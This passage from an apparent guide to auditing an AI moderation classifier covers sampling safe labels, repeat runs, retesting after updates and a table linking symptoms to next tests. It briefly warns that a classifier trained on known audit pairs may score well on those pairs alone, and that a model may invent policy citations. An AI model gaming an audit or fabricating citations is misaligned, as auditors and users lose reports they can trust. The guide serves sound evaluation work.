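She should report all three figures: 70% for borderline posts, 92% for ordinary posts and about 90% overall. A newspaper that often quotes threats will care most about the figure for borderline posts.

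Auditors need to sample safe labels and report the results separately. Many classifiers attach no citation to these labels, and Article 17 of the DSA requires no statement of reasons for leaving a post up. Yet a wrong safe label can leave a threat online, and the DSA lets a person who reported a post complain if the platform decides not to remove it. With no citation to check, the experts have to search the full policy for a rule that the post breaks.

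Violations are usually rare among posts labeled safe, so a small sample can miss them. If the experts find no violations in 200 of these posts, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% (the 95% upper limit). At that rate, a platform that labels a million posts safe every day would miss 15,000 violations a day. The auditor can check more of the posts that the classifier almost labeled unsafe, as long as she weights the results in the same way.

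Some safe labels depend on an exemption. If the classifier labels the newspaper's post safe, it could cite rule 4.3, and the experts could check this citation like any other. Mixing these cases with safe labels that have no citation would hide how well the classifier does on each.

### Running the classifier again

A single run can give an unrepresentative result. AI search features also vary between runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) mentions an earlier finding of 33% inconsistency in whether Google's AI summary appeared for a given query. An auditor might run each unedited input five times with the live system's settings, then separately report how often all five labels agree and how often all five citations agree. For example, a classifier may always answer "unsafe" but alternate between citing the rule on threats and a rule on intimidation.

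Running the classifier five times on the same 100 pairs gives a better estimate of how it treats each pair, but it doesn't produce 500 independent cases. The auditor should calculate her confidence interval using a sample size of 100.

The results apply only to the system she tested. Her report should therefore record the versions of the model, the source library and the policy, together with the search settings and any thresholds. Each kind of change calls for different retesting:

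- **A new model.** Rerun the whole audit, because the new model may read the same rules differently.
- **A changed source library.** Check that searches still return the right rules and exceptions, then repeat the tests on precedents and the support sample.
- **A changed policy.** Work out the correct labels again, relabel affected precedents, and test the amended rule together with its neighbours.

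Reusing the same pairs makes a comparison more sensitive. Suppose a model passes 62 of 100 pairs before an update and 72 after it. If the auditor used a different set of pairs each time, chance could easily explain the difference. With the same pairs, the auditor can count the changes in each direction. If the new model passes 14 pairs the old one failed and fails 4 the old one passed, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

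The platform may also train its model on pairs it has already seen, so the auditor should keep some pairs secret and add new ones each time. If the score rises on the old pairs but not on the new ones, the classifier has probably learned the old pairs specifically.

### From symptoms to the next test

A poor result seldom identifies a single cause, but it can narrow the search.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
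|---|---|---|
| The cited rule was not among those retrieved. | The model invented the citation or used a number from an older policy. | Compare the citation with the search log and earlier versions of the policy. |
| The cited rule fits, but an exception applies. | The search missed the exception, or the model overlooked it. | Add the exception to the input and rerun the classifier. |
| The explanation states the rule correctly, but the post doesn't meet one of its elements. | The model misread the post or ignored a word in the rule. | Change the missing fact in the post and see whether the label responds. |
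| Most citations are supported, but labels rarely follow a rule change. | The label depends on familiar words or on training. | Test two posts under two opposing policies. |
| Labels change as often under paraphrase as under a real rule change. | The labels are unstable or depend on the rule's wording. | Run the unedited input several times. |
| The label stays the same between runs, but the citation changes. | Several rules justify the label, or the model picks citations by matching words. | Remove the cited rules separately and together, then run a planting test. |
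| Reversing the precedents' labels changes the decision, but the citation names only a rule. | Precedents influence the label without appearing in the citation. | Remove the precedents and compare the probability of "unsafe". |
| Support falls after a policy change. | The library contains old rules or outdated precedents. | Find the entries by version and rerun the affected posts with current ones. |
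| Experts approve the citations, but many users win their appeals. | The experts saw too little of the policy or the context, or the sample missed the disputed posts. | Have new experts judge the appealed posts with the full policy and context. |
| Experts find many violations among safe labels. | The search missed a rule, or background documents made the post look harmless. | Insert the missing rule, then separately remove the background documents. |
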